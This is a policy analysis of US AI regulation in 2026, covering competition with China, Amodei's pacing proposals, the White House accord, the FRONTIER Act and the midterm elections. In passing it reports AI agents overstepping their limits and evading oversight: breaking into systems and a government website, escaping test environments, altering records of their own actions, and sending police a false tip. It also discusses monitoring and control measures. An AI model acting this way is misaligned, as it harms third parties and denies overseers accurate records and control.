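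A few weeks of paperwork would slow American AI developers but would not erase their lead over China, which is large and comes from better chips, more computing capacity and more spending. David Feith, in an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, reported that Nvidia's best AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

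But an advantage in chips does not guarantee an equally large lead in models. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, found organizations in both countries competing near the frontier of AI capabilities. If Chinese labs are only months behind, a rule that delayed every American release by three months could matter a lot.

American policy can also slow the labs that are catching up. In November 2026, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* reported that new American limits on using overseas data centers, along with measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against "distillation" (training a model on a stronger model's answers), were delaying Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) describes the broader claim that China's progress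 depends so closely on America's that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too. That is probably partly true, but Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that distillation does "not fully explain" China's progress, because Chinese labs have also made genuine innovations. Chinese labs would therefore lose some help if American labs slowed down, but they would continue to make progress.

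**Losing the lead would be worse than the risks.** This is partly a value judgment. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled a powerful AI system in late 2022, before any American company did. Many Americans would have found that alarming, and a government that uses AI for censorship and surveillance could do more of both with the best models. But the catastrophes the bills describe would be just as deadly if an American model caused them.

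The two aims also overlap. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to protect their models' weights from theft, and a stolen model could quickly erase the US lead. China may also restrict its models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a hawkish Washington think tank, cited a Reuters report that China was considering export controls on its own models, and attributed the discussion to concern about their hacking abilities. If both governments restrict their strongest models, an American rule would weaken the US position less than the argument assumes.

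People who make the China argument rarely say how much delay they expect or how much risk they would accept to avoid it. Without those numbers, the argument would rule out a two-day delay as well as a two-year one.

### Did China's own rules hold it back?

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, answered the argument in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026). He wrote that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years under "the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations."

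The most important Chinese rule took effect in 2023. Companies must register a generative AI model and test it before releasing it to the public. They ask the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, such as subverting state power, and at least 90% of its answers must be "correct". They must also screen its training data. This slowed companies down at first. Some waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. But the leading Chinese labs then produced models that competed with American ones, and DeepSeek's success in early 2025 wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off American tech stocks.

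Sheehan did not say that the rules caused this. He thinks that money, researchers and computing power matter far more than regulation, and that American companies' advantages in money and computing power helped them regain some of their lead over the past year. He also credits China's approach to regulation, in which officials issue narrow rules quickly and revise them often. Those officials learned how the technology works through frequent meetings with companies.

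His comparison has several weaknesses. China might have caught up faster without the rules, and the companies that abandoned generative AI might have built something good. Chinese labs also had what the USCC calls "sustained state support", which American labs could not count on to offset the cost of regulation. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower can study what has already worked.

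China's rules also differ in that they mainly concern what a model tells the public. The 2023 measures require companies to "adhere to core socialist values", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. A lab can meet that demand late in development by filtering the model's answers. The FRONTIER Act would also cover a model's internal use and could stop its training, which might interfere more with research. Sheehan wrote that American proposals under serious consideration would impose far lighter compliance burdens than China's, but he published this the day before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, so he could not have taken its suspension power into account. He is probably still right about routine compliance, because their bill does not require government approval before a release.

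China's record is strong evidence against the claim that binding rules must ruin an AI industry. The Chinese rules were more burdensome than the FRONTIER Act's routine duties, and Chinese labs had less computing power and less money to comply with them. Users abroad have also adopted their models despite the censorship, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026). The record is weaker evidence that rules do no harm, since Chinese companies lost months waiting for approval in 2023. An American lab with a lead of only a few months would have more reason to fear such a wait than a Chinese lab that was already behind.

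## Late August to early October 2026: Trump's response when AI executives asked for rules

Trump defended the AI industry again when Michael Cohen, once his fixer, interviewed him for a program broadcast in full on August 23. This time the subject was data centers. Trump said communities that refused them were "making a mistake" because the centers brought "tremendous amounts of jobs and money". He also said that the United States led China in AI "by a lot", and that data centers did not take power from the grid because the companies were "making their own power plants".

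That last claim is only partly true. Falconer (2026) pointed out in *Trump says rejecting data centers is "a mistake"* that some data centers are building plants that supply them directly, but others will draw on the grid. Trump's own Ratepayer Protection Pledge, from March, pushed operators to build, bring or buy the power they needed and to cover the cost of related infrastructure. The pledge would be pointless if they all ran on private power plants already.

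On data centers, Trump was at odds with the states and with part of his own party. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said the data center companies had "dug their own grave" by failing to win local support, and he told regulators to make the companies pay the full cost of the electrical equipment they required. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year moratorium on the largest centers. Candidates from both parties were campaigning for pauses on data centers.

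Three weeks later, the head of an AI company asked for regulation. Until then, Trump had been able to describe it as something politicians wanted to impose on the companies.

### What Amodei asked governments to do

On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

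In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no worse behaved, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was guessing about models that did not exist yet, though he could see what his own company was building.

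He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. He did not mean a halt to training. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but he believed that an extra year or two would now be well spent.

The plan had three steps, and each needed something different from governments.

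1. **Evaluators inside the companies.** Each frontier developer would give a team from an outside body such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how models were trained. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors.
2. **Coordination among companies in democracies.** The companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. Amodei wrote that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competitors who agree on how fast to improve their products risk breaking antitrust law, and the Associated Press reported that he had asked for a narrow waiver covering safety talks.
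3. **Coordination between countries.** The United States and its allies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and would have to work out how to verify them.

Only the first step bears on Trump's August remark, because it asks governments to compel companies. It also resembles the most expensive part of the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers open their records, staff and systems to a licensed verifier. Evaluators who work in the building every day would arguably be more intrusive than a verifier who reports every six months. Amodei was therefore asking governments to impose something on his industry at least as demanding as what was before Congress. He was not endorsing that bill, however, and he did not set out principles for legislation until November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

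In his second step he asks the government for permission, and in his third he asks it for diplomacy, which no company can conduct itself. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not end the United States' lead, but that depends heavily on the third step, the one he was least sure of.

### How much the other executives agreed

Elon Musk answered "Dario is right" on X and repeated his view that human-level AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing its development, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Axios later reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also backed the call. Within days, the heads of four leading American developers had said in some form that the industry was moving too fast.

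Their promises differed. Musk's three words committed xAI to nothing, and "considering" committed to little more. OpenAI did give some things up. It had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen the safeguards, and at the end of the month Altman said it would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the same day, though, it announced products designed to make its AI more persistent and independent. The executives seem to have agreed that everyone should slow down together, but except for Anthropic's promise on evaluators, there is little sign that any of them meant to slow down before the others did.

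A slowdown may suit whichever company is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that competition was pushing the companies towards recklessness, but noted that Anthropic was ahead, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. He asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

His objection is strongest against Amodei's second step, in which the companies would help decide how fast they develop AI. It is weaker against the first, which places outsiders inside the companies and asks governments to make the rule binding. If the plan was a trick to preserve Anthropic's lead, it is odd that Musk and Altman supported it, since it would have put them at a disadvantage.

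### Ireland, September 13: "whoever wins AI wins"

The next day, while Trump was watching the Irish Open at his golf resort in Doonbeg, a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or be regulated. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins."

In *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), carried by ABC7 Chicago, the Associated Press reported that Trump acknowledged the need for some regulation. His words, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," were a little weaker, since they grant that rules are possible but not that they are needed. He named no guardrails and went straight on to complain that "negative forces" were raising the subject and "bringing up things that won't happen".

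Trump did not say who the negative forces were. He may have meant Democrats, activists, or Amodei, who had published his essay the day before. The phrase let him avoid openly disagreeing with executives he had praised in July for their "great work". It also let him leave out that some of what people feared had already happened. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

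Unlike the August remark, this one came with a reason. "Out of business" was about harm to companies, while "whoever wins AI wins" is an argument that rules would hurt the country, even if every company could easily afford to comply. Trump gave the same argument in May for calling off the signing of his executive order.

On September 14, Trump posted that the country needed a "SMART PRESIDENT", CBS News reported. That describes how his administration had dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI in June, case by case. A capable president with good advisers might do this well, and faster than a rulemaking agency, but the arrangement lasts only as long as the president does. Anyone who feared how a later Democratic administration would use the FRONTIER Act's suspension power should have been at least as nervous about that administration relying on its own judgment with no statute.

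### Congress and the September recess

With the House about to leave for the last part of September, Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries criticized Republican leaders for letting members return to their districts. He wanted "decisive action now so that we can slow down" and pointed out that the chief executives had acknowledged the need. He said AI would be a high priority when House Democrats met that Tuesday.

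Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that it "doesn't run away", and he called the matter a "top priority for me and for the Congress". He also wanted the country to keep its edge over China, and he told everybody not to panic. He planned "one big meeting" with the industry's leaders. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, expected officials to hold their own meetings that week and said Trump wanted to hear from members of Congress too.

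Neither Johnson nor Jeffries said what Congress should pass. The AP reporters attributed this to a long-standing reluctance to regulate the technology industry, and noted that even narrow attempts had failed. Two days later another AP story, published as PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), described the industry's warnings as meeting "political intransigence" in Washington. Its headline described Trump and Congress as "not rushing to act".

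Jeffries had a fair point, since the Speaker had called the issue a top priority and then sent everyone home. But two more weeks probably would not have produced a law. At best, the Energy and Commerce Committee might have held a markup of the FRONTIER Act, which would still have needed a floor vote and the support of 60 senators.

Both parties were also divided, as they had been in the summer. Democrats agreed that Congress should act on AI, but not on whether to give up the state laws in exchange. Republicans disagreed about that too, and about whether developers needed audits or lighter rules. Keeping members in Washington would have given them useful time to argue about these questions, but would not have settled them.

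Democrats also had an election to think about. The week before, at an event with Jeffries, Barack Obama had urged them to make AI a campaign issue and present their own safety plan. The recess gave Democrats an easy charge that they could make without first settling their differences over preemption.

Johnson's remarks are the most useful part of this exchange for judging Trump's August claim that Congress wanted to regulate AI companies out of business. Five weeks after that claim, Johnson, who controls the House floor, was talking about "some guardrails" and American competitiveness in almost the same words as Trump. The most powerful member of the House therefore did not want ruinous rules, even if others in Congress did.

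### The lunch of September 29

Johnson got his meeting on September 29, over lunch at the White House. It was supposed to be private, but afterwards Trump led Johnson and several chief executives out to the driveway and took questions for about half an hour.

The lunch produced an agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed. Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed for their companies. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI while Altman was giving a speech to software developers.

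The text is about a page long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. This covers risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats, and the company should also make sure that its models do not break into systems "in unintended ways".
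- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into "laws or regulations".

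The accord is better than the ceremony might suggest. Its second layer targets a real failure in July, when OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on the tests in question. A team assigned to check the monitoring might have noticed. The accord also covers training and internal use, so unlike Trump's voluntary review, it applies to models that a company never plans to sell.

The weakness is that every layer answers to the company, and nobody outside can make it act on the auditor's findings. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If so, people inside OpenAI were already raising the alarm, but nobody had to listen. The accord addresses this with a board committee, which could help if the directors are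 stubborn enough. But directors also have a duty to the business, and their company may be competing for customers and investors.

The accord, Amodei's first step and the FRONTIER Act all rely on outside checks, but they differ in what stands behind them.

| | White House accord | Amodei's first step | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary for Anthropic; he wants governments to require it of others | Law, if Congress passes it |
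| Outside check | An auditor or evaluator assesses the controls | Evaluators work inside the company | Yearly audit for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for the very largest |
| Incident reports | Internal, up to the board | The evaluators report incidents | To the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| Fines | None | None proposed | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

### "Morally binding"

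On the driveway, a reporter asked Trump who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking. "It's not AI, it's SI," he replied, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), and he went on to explain the new name. He had signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Another reporter asked whether this was about more than a name. When a reporter next asked whether the accord was binding in any way, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding, yeah."

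Trump never returned to the first question in that exchange. His March framework would protect developers when somebody else uses a model to break the law. In the Hugging Face case, nobody had told the agents to attack the company, so no customer could be blamed for misusing them. When a reporter asked what a bad actor could do with the technology, Trump talked about its potential benefits in medicine.

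Trump spoke for about 18 of the 32 minutes. Johnson and Musk each spoke for a minute and a half, and Amodei, whose essay had started the month's argument, spoke for 36 seconds.

The signatories left with different ideas of what they had signed. Trump called it "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection", and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start and said the companies wanted customers to trust that the technology "works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The text supports both readings, since it commits the companies to checks now and leaves the question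 of laws for an unspecified later date.

Trump also said that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools and would soon name an official to lead White House policy on AI, steps that could matter more than the accord. He did not say who would sit on the board or what it could do. If it could only give advice, it would add little to the advisory council that Sacks already co-chaired. To punish companies, it would need powers from Congress, and it would then closely resemble the new federal regulator that Trump had told Congress not to create in his March framework.

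### How far Trump moved from his August remark

The politics had changed by the end of September, which probably explains much of Trump's shift. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report on the lunch published by The Straits Times, cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20. In that poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The midterms were five weeks away. Trump had softened even on data centers. In August he said the communities were making a mistake, but now he said the companies would make them "happy" with "massive contributions".

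Trump still preferred controls that companies accepted voluntarily to duties that Congress imposed. The June review, the electricity pledge and the accord all worked this way. On the morning of the lunch he was still promising not to "stifle" the technology. The one law he wanted from Congress that day would write the term "super intelligence" into statute.

Trump became willing to let more be asked of AI companies. In July he was "looking at controls", in August he was complaining about Congress, and on September 13 he described guardrails as something "we can put" in place. By September 29 he had signed a text endorsing outside audits, board oversight and the possibility of later regulation, none of which the March framework had mentioned for frontier developers. He had also stopped treating people who raised the subject as "negative forces", at least in their presence. AI was one of several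 topics in an interview with him that TIME (2026) published on October 1, but a signed text is firmer evidence of his position than anything he says in an interview.

The accord makes Trump's August remark harder to defend. An outside auditor costs roughly the same whether a company hires one because it promised the president or because a statute requires it. A voluntary audit is still a lighter burden, because the company can keep it narrow and faces no fine for skipping it. But audits were the best-known part of the FRONTIER Act, and Trump cannot have believed on September 29 that audits as such would destroy the industry, since its leaders had just agreed to them and were standing behind him. Any objection he still had to the bill must have been to its fines, the reports to the Commerce Department and the power to suspend a model, or simply to Congress giving the orders.

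## October to December 2026: AI legislation around the midterm elections

The White House accord of September 29 said that its voluntary measures might eventually become law, but two months later none had. On December 2, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summed up the eleven weeks since Amodei's call for a slowdown as "no new laws, no real enforcement". The Congress that Trump had complained about in August had a month left to pass an AI bill.

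### The bills after August

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, pushed for a committee markup and vote in September and wanted to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). But in early September the U.S. House still listed no action on the bill since it went to two committees on July 23. There is no sign that either committee voted on it later.

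Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Members had introduced dozens of bills by then, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills. Senators usually fast-track a bill by asking for unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse, so a blocked request is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would have voted.

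The annual defense bill was the best remaining chance for AI legislation, since Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October. The related AI proposals were mostly about the military. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress called for limits on the Pentagon's own systems. Vincent (2026) reported on October 8, in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, that a separate Senate bill would require the defense secretary to set reporting requirements for large AI contractors. A company could avoid those requirements by not selling to the Pentagon.

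In November the argument over the defense bill turned to chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to add stricter export controls after a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after reports about his relationship with a major customer's former executive, whom US intelligence officials considered a Chinese asset. Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to take Huang back, and the directors did so 11 days after he left.

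Export controls can cost an AI company more than an audit would, because they take away customers. As of May 11, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. In an opinion column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave the chip measures out of the bill to avoid harming the industry. But by May neither company had delivered any of the approved chips, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending the model involved, the H200, to China, so a ban would not have reduced its sales, at least in the short run. Commerce also issued an interim rule on advanced chips on November 16, without waiting for Congress.

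### A task force, and the FTC's subpoenas

Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September. In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to study the risks and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. One of its three vice chairs, Scott Kupor, is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The assessment is therefore due around February 1, 2027, about a month into the new Congress.

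On October 16, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. One was CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The agencies advised developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. This was sensible advice after July, and it might have helped OpenAI, whose agents had altered records of their own actions.

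According to CBS News, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating in the summer whether Anthropic and OpenAI had violated consumer-protection law. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies for documents on recent security incidents and on their safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

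OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more incidents involving their AI agents in October, giving investigators more to ask about. On October 2, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked an Australian government website. A week later, Anthropic revealed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department site and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

The FTC didn't need a new law for this. Its founding statute, as amended in 1938, bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices in most industries. A company deceives customers if it misleads them about something that matters to their decisions, for example by advertising safeguards that don't work. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

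Those tests don't fit the July incidents well. The agents broke into other companies' systems, and little consumer harm is known to have followed. A deception case might be easier to bring if the FTC found that a developer's safety practices didn't match what it had told customers.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this ban. It can negotiate or impose an order, then seek penalties if the company breaks it. In data-privacy cases, these orders have often required outside assessments every two years for 20 years, as Facebook's did in 2012. The FTC could therefore require regular outside checks of an AI developer, much as the FRONTIER Act would, but only for a company it had investigated and only on matters related to the violation.

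Anthropic publicly filed its plans to sell shares on October 26, the day Axios reported the demands for testimony. The company warned investors that it would probably continue to face "disproportionate government scrutiny", and that the probe could be costly and significantly change how it designs its models. The Pentagon's blacklisting and the June export controls had given it reason to worry. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was also a vice chair of Trump's new task force, so the official investigating the companies was helping to shape the administration's AI policy. Still, OpenAI had received subpoenas too, and an investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law.

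### The election of November 3

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By December 1 they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats. They also flipped six governorships, which gave them 30 and their first majority of governors since 2011.

*US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. A CBS exit poll found that large majorities, both nationally and in every state with a close Senate race, opposed a data center in their own community. Those opponents leaned towards Democratic candidates.

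National polls taken before the election found wide unease about AI itself. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The two questions measure mood more than policy preferences, since somebody can be somewhat concerned about extinction and still oppose a new federal regulator.

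As an election issue, AI probably helped Democrats in some places, mainly through opposition to data centers. But NBC's question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about an electricity bill gave the same answer as one afraid of rogue agents. People who already planned to vote Democratic may also have been more likely to oppose data centers, in which case the opposition didn't win their votes. And majorities of both parties told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, so that view alone would not make voters switch parties.

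The result had simpler explanations. A president's party usually loses House seats in a midterm, and Hendrix wrote that the election was widely seen as an "extraordinary repudiation" of Trump and his party. The exit polls show that AI had become an important issue, but not that it decided control of either chamber. They give even less reason to think that voters were choosing between audits and voluntary reviews.

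The executives had become a problem for politicians too. In late October, Curi (2026) described them in *Washington's message to AI execs* as a "monumental political liability". Before the election, a Republican could hope that standing beside them at the White House would look like leadership, but that was harder to believe afterwards.

### Who will control AI bills in January

When the new Congress convenes on January 3, Democrats will chair every committee. Two House committees handled the FRONTIER Act. In the outgoing Congress, Frank Pallone of New Jersey was the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, and Zoe Lofgren of California was the senior Democrat on the Science Committee. The senior member usually becomes chair. Maria Cantwell, who has supported a uniform federal standard, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz has chaired. Trahan and Obernolte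 would need to reintroduce their bill, this time with Trahan in the majority and Obernolte in the minority.

Some Democrats wanted a new committee for AI alone. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined to rule one out. In November, Semafor reported that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland had backed a joint House and Senate committee, but Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer over him as leader on December 1, and Schumer had not taken a position.

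Select committees often can only investigate and recommend, leaving the ordinary committees to write the bills, so a new panel might hold good hearings without speeding up legislation. Leaving AI with the existing committees also has a drawback, because the summer's bills had already given four departments a claim to supervise developers.

Investigations will be easier than laws because a committee can issue a subpoena without Trump's signature or 60 votes in the Senate. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked on election night that Democrats would have to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects promises to investigate AI companies, data centers, the industry's ties to the White House and other subjects. After Nvidia reinstated Huang, Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and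 wide-ranging investigation" of the company and of the Commerce Department.

Passing a law will still take Republican votes. If Democrats stay united, they will need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. To override a veto if every member votes, they will need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Trump called himself a "great blocker" in the August interview. After November, the veto is his main way to block bills because he can no longer rely on Republican chairs to leave them in committee.

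In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) wrote that members of the new Congress had an appetite for "heavy-handed AI regulation", but that the need to get past Trump's veto could usefully push them towards lighter rules. Anthropic warned investors in its October filing that some proposed legislation could nationalize frontier AI systems or require their shutdown. Companies are supposed to list serious dangers in such filings even when they are unlikely, so the warning is not a forecast of what Congress will pass.

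The main bargaining will probably be over state laws. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) concluded that the result had upended Republican plans to override them. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), published by Lawfare on December 7, agreed that the patchwork of state laws would survive but considered a federal standard still possible. These views are compatible, because a Democratic Congress is very unlikely to ban state rules without replacing them, but Democrats may have to override some state laws to get Trump to sign a bill that imposes real duties.

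States can act without the federal government. Democrats won attorney general's offices in states including Texas, Ohio and Iowa. The August demand that OpenAI halt its tests was written on the letterhead of Iowa's Republican attorney general's office. That office's pressure on companies may not change much under a Democrat.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's five principles

While Congress was campaigning, Anthropic drafted its own bill and gave it to a small number of congressional offices. Politico obtained a copy in October. Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine frontier models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Commerce would have to go to federal court to block a dangerous model.

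AI safety advocates said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argued that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's SB 53. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company would revise the section on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds.

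On November 30, Amodei published the second part of his essay, which sets out principles for a much stronger law. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Michael Parekh, a technology commentator, goes through the principles in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026).

- **Risk assessments.** A developer would assess every frontier model when it starts training or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
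- **Testing and audits.** A government agency, or outside bodies that it licenses, would test models for biological, cyber and other dangers. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The outside evaluators whom Amodei had asked for in September would become mandatory, and would work much as bank examiners do.
- **A speed limit.** A developer would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
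- **Capability thresholds.** An agency would hold back models whose abilities had grown faster than their safeguards.

The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei wants to prevent "recursive self-improvement", in which each AI model builds a better one and people lose track of what is happening. Suppose a company trains a better model every four months. Without a wait, each model could work on its successor for all four months. With a 60-day wait, it would have two months, and with a 90-day wait, only one month. Researchers could study the model during the wait. The company could keep using its older models to develop the new one, so progress would continue more slowly.

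Amodei had considered limiting how much computing companies could use to make models more capable. He now prefers thresholds based on what models can do, because a company can then move faster by making its models safer. But these thresholds require someone to measure both the danger and the safeguards well enough to justify stopping a training run, and researchers still disagree about how to do that.

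| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, at Commerce's request | A government agency |
| Grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage | Dangerous abilities without matching safeguards |
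| State laws | Overrides the three state frontier laws | Overrides some, including California's | Leaves most of them standing |

Parekh thought that the power to block training, combined with the capability thresholds, amounted to "something close to a license to train". That description is fair, and these provisions make Amodei's proposal more restrictive than the FRONTIER Act. Trump's June order had ruled out using its review system to create a licensing requirement. But Amodei shared one of the industry's complaints about Trump's methods. He wanted the agency to follow a defined procedure so that officials could not make arbitrary decisions in secret.

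The principles also reversed part of Anthropic's October draft. Amodei now said that federal law should mainly set a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The backlash against the leaked bill may have influenced him, although he had already opposed the 2025 ban on state AI rules.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI could surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before going further. They did not say what role the government should play. Demis Hassabis also endorsed a call that day by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Axios that week that "there is no path forward without regulation".

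### Sacks's objection, and the replies to it

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the charge he had made against Anthropic a year earlier. This time he said the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models. He said the approach would fail for the many small custom models that businesses were starting to use.

Amodei does not seem to have answered Sacks directly. He had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation drew accusations of regulatory capture. The best reply to Sacks is that the plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a manufacturer that adapts a small model to sort invoices would not have to do anything. Sacks's objection would be stronger if Congress defined "near the frontier" loosely, or if a company had to pay for tests to prove that its model fell below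 a capability threshold.

VandeHei and Allen instead answered, citing AI safety advocates, that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. If that is right, exempting small models is a weakness in Amodei's plan, but covering them would bring back the costs Sacks warned about.

The speed limit is also an odd choice for a company trying to hold back its competitors. A developer with a significantly more capable model would have to wait, so the rule would slow the leader most and give the others time to catch up. Audits and embedded evaluators are better evidence for Sacks, since a new company trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for them before it had much revenue.

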